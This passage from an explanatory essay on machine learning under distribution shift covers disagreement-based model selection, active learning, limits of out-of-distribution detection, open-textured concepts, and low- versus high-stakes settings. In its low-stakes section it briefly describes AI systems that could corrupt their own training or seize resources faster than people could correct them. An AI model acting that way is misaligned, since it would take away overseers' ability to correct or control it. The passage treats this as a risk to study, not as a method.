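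In one test, Lee and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using images in which every waterbird was on a water background and every landbird was on land. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Two heads trained to disagree reached 82.4% after selection, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With four labels from the new distribution, the method beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels. It also reached 90.4% when classifying tumours in images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five rival methods.

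It did less well on CelebA's photographs of faces, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using group labels, but none of the three rivals exceeded 40.6% without them.

Statistical independence is also not always the right target. Suppose the new images contain equal numbers of cows and camels, but 90% of the cows still stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. If one head identified the animal perfectly and another the background, their outputs would have about 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the penalty would push them away from the correct answers.

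The method also cannot help if the features have lost the distinction. Opening one tank with a blank gauge does not settle whether "blank" means full or empty, because the next such tank may have different contents. Several similar disagreements are therefore worth labelling, even when one label is enough to choose a head.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong's group applied the same idea to the game of that name, where agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin was not at the end, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm then produced two hypotheses about the goal, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each, giving the agent one bit of information. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of altered levels, compared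 with 59.13% for the standard agent.

A second version, which received no human answer and maximised the average of the two hypothetical rewards, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. An agent can also act well under both readings when no fact would settle which is right. For example, a driver can drain the watered tank and refill it with petrol, so that it is full in both senses. The evidence from CoinRun is limited because the algorithm is proprietary and the researchers tested it in only one game.

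### Choosing which cases to label

All these methods need inputs from the new distribution. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that accuracy on familiar data sometimes predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data very well, but sometimes the two are unrelated or negatively correlated. So we can't reliably choose which decoder to keep by testing on familiar data.

Theorists call asking only about disputed inputs *disagreement-based active learning*. It can require far fewer labels than random sampling. Suppose the concept is "u is at least t" for some unknown t between 0 and 1. Each question about the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so 20 answers locate t to within one part in a million. Reaching the same precision with random examples would take on the order of a million labels.

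*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses a standard measure of the possible saving, the *disagreement coefficient*. For each error rate r above some minimum, take all decoders that err with probability at most r, find the probability that at least two of them disagree on an input, and divide by r. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. In the example, with u spread evenly over [0,1], these decoders have thresholds within r of t. They disagree only on inputs within r of t, which have probability at most 2r, so the coefficient is at most 2. A low coefficient means that the disputed region shrinks as fast as the error rate, which keeps the questions focused on a small set of inputs.

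If two decoders agree almost surely under P, a pool of inputs drawn from P will almost surely contain no input on which they differ. Someone has to construct such an input or collect it from a source other than P.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A system can also refuse to answer and pass the input to a person. This suits open cases especially well, because a forced answer would hide that someone has to make a decision. The usual approach is *out-of-distribution detection*, which is meant to identify inputs that were not drawn from the training distribution.

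No detector can perfectly separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if their distributions overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, unfamiliar ones over the interval from 0.8 to 1.8, and the two are equally common. A fifth of each lies between 0.8 and 1, where nothing distinguishes them, so every detector is wrong at least 10% of the time.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves several impossibility theorems. It also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for learning when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are fixed but their proportions are unknown. Roughly, a single rule must do almost as well on each kind of input as the best rule for that kind alone. Overlap between the distributions violates this condition, because the best rule for unfamiliar inputs alone is to reject everything.

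A detector can't always learn to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs when the two don't overlap, either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes *uniform* learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the necessary size can depend on the case. For example, suppose familiar inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 except for one gap, and unfamiliar inputs fall in the gap. Enough data will reveal any particular gap, but no fixed sample size will reveal every gap, because gaps can be arbitrarily narrow. The paper shows that letting the sample size vary makes several cases learnable that aren't uniformly learnable, but that some cases remain unlearnable even when the distributions don't overlap.

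Detectors can learn more if they are also trained on unlabelled inputs from deployment. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method called Separate And Learn, which picks out likely outliers from these inputs and trains a detector to distinguish them from familiar, labelled examples. The method has error bounds for both steps. It can learn only from outliers that have already appeared, so it offers little protection against the first outlier of a new kind.

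*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect outliers. The models share labelled data and initial parameters but acquire different biases from unlabelled data. They agree on familiar kinds of input and tend to disagree on others, so comparing them can expose an outlier even when each model is confident in its answer. If all the models make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

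A detector that sees only the features can't flag a gauge stuck at "full", because "full" is a perfectly familiar reading.

Abstention also creates unnecessary review work when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 99% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it will flag about 100 familiar ones and one unfamiliar one. Reviewers who find nothing unusual 99% of the time may stop looking carefully. In some settings, such as steering a car at speed, there may be no time to ask anyone.

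### Adding cases from the unvisited region

Developers can add the unfamiliar states to training, and in CoinRun changing just 2% of the levels helped. Suppose a fraction λ of examples comes from a new distribution R and the rest from P. A state is then at most 1/λ times as likely under R as under the mixture, so by the earlier bound on density ratios, a decoder with error rate ε on the mixture has an error rate of at most ε/λ on R. With λ = 2% and ε = 10⁻⁴, that is at most 0.5%.

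The bound covers only new cases like those in R, and someone has to think of those cases first. For linear decoders, the span condition shows which directions the existing cases leave undetermined. For more flexible decoders, disagreements between decoders can suggest cases, but they won't reveal a possibility that none of the decoders accounts for.

Labelling an open case changes the concept instead of measuring it. If developers label watered tanks "not full", they have decided what "full" will mean for this decoder. Shapiro and Roberts describe how a community can decide such a case one way or the other, let the word have more than one sense, or coin new terms. New terms may work best here. "No room for more" and "enough fuel for the full range" can each have its own labels and decoder, so a user can see when one is true and the other is false.

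*Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* gives examples from mathematics, where people proved theorems about area and polyhedra long before anyone defined these terms rigorously. The later definitions appear to leave no open texture. Outside mathematics, a new definition usually settles only the cases people had in mind. For example, "enough fuel for the full range" becomes unclear if someone converts the vehicle to run partly on electricity.

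### Low stakes and high stakes

How much of this is worth doing depends on how much harm an error would do and whether people can correct it in time. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the errors do much harm in total.

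Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the delay, measured in decisions, before new data affects the system, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. If the constant is 1 and the delay is 100 decisions, the limit is 100,000ρ over a million decisions, or 0.1ρ per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.01ρ per decision.

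Standard theorems give such a bound for gradient descent when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks generally aren't convex, so Christiano argues only that it is reasonable to expect something similar. The argument also assumes that the training objective is right. If supervisors judge every tank by its gauge, retraining will never correct the errors caused by a stuck gauge, even if each one does little harm.

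A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world where every large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could do great damage there if people didn't understand the steps. The definition of low-stakes excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources, because people could not then correct them.

In a high-stakes setting, a single exception may be unacceptable even if the average error rate is low. Suppose a decoder has an error rate of 10⁻⁶, its errors are independent, and people use it a million times. The expected number of errors is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Suppose also that a detector flags 1% of all uses, including 99% of the errors, and that a person can correctly review each flagged case for $5. The table shows the expected total cost.

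| | $10 per error | $10 million per error |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $10 | $10 million |
| Review of flagged cases | about $50,000 | about $150,000 |

Reviewing 10,000 cases costs $50,000, which is worthwhile if it saves $9.9 million but not if it saves less than $10. Review lowers the chance of at least one uncorrected error from 63% to about 1%. If an error would cause irreversible harm, such as a death, even 1% may be too high. Reaching 1% without review would require an error rate of about 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would require about 300 million independent test examples without an error.

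The detector's 99% catch rate is just as hard to establish. Measuring it requires a collection of errors, and at this error rate a million ordinary uses produce about one. Testers would have to construct the rest, and a detector that catches those may still miss kinds of error that nobody thought to construct.
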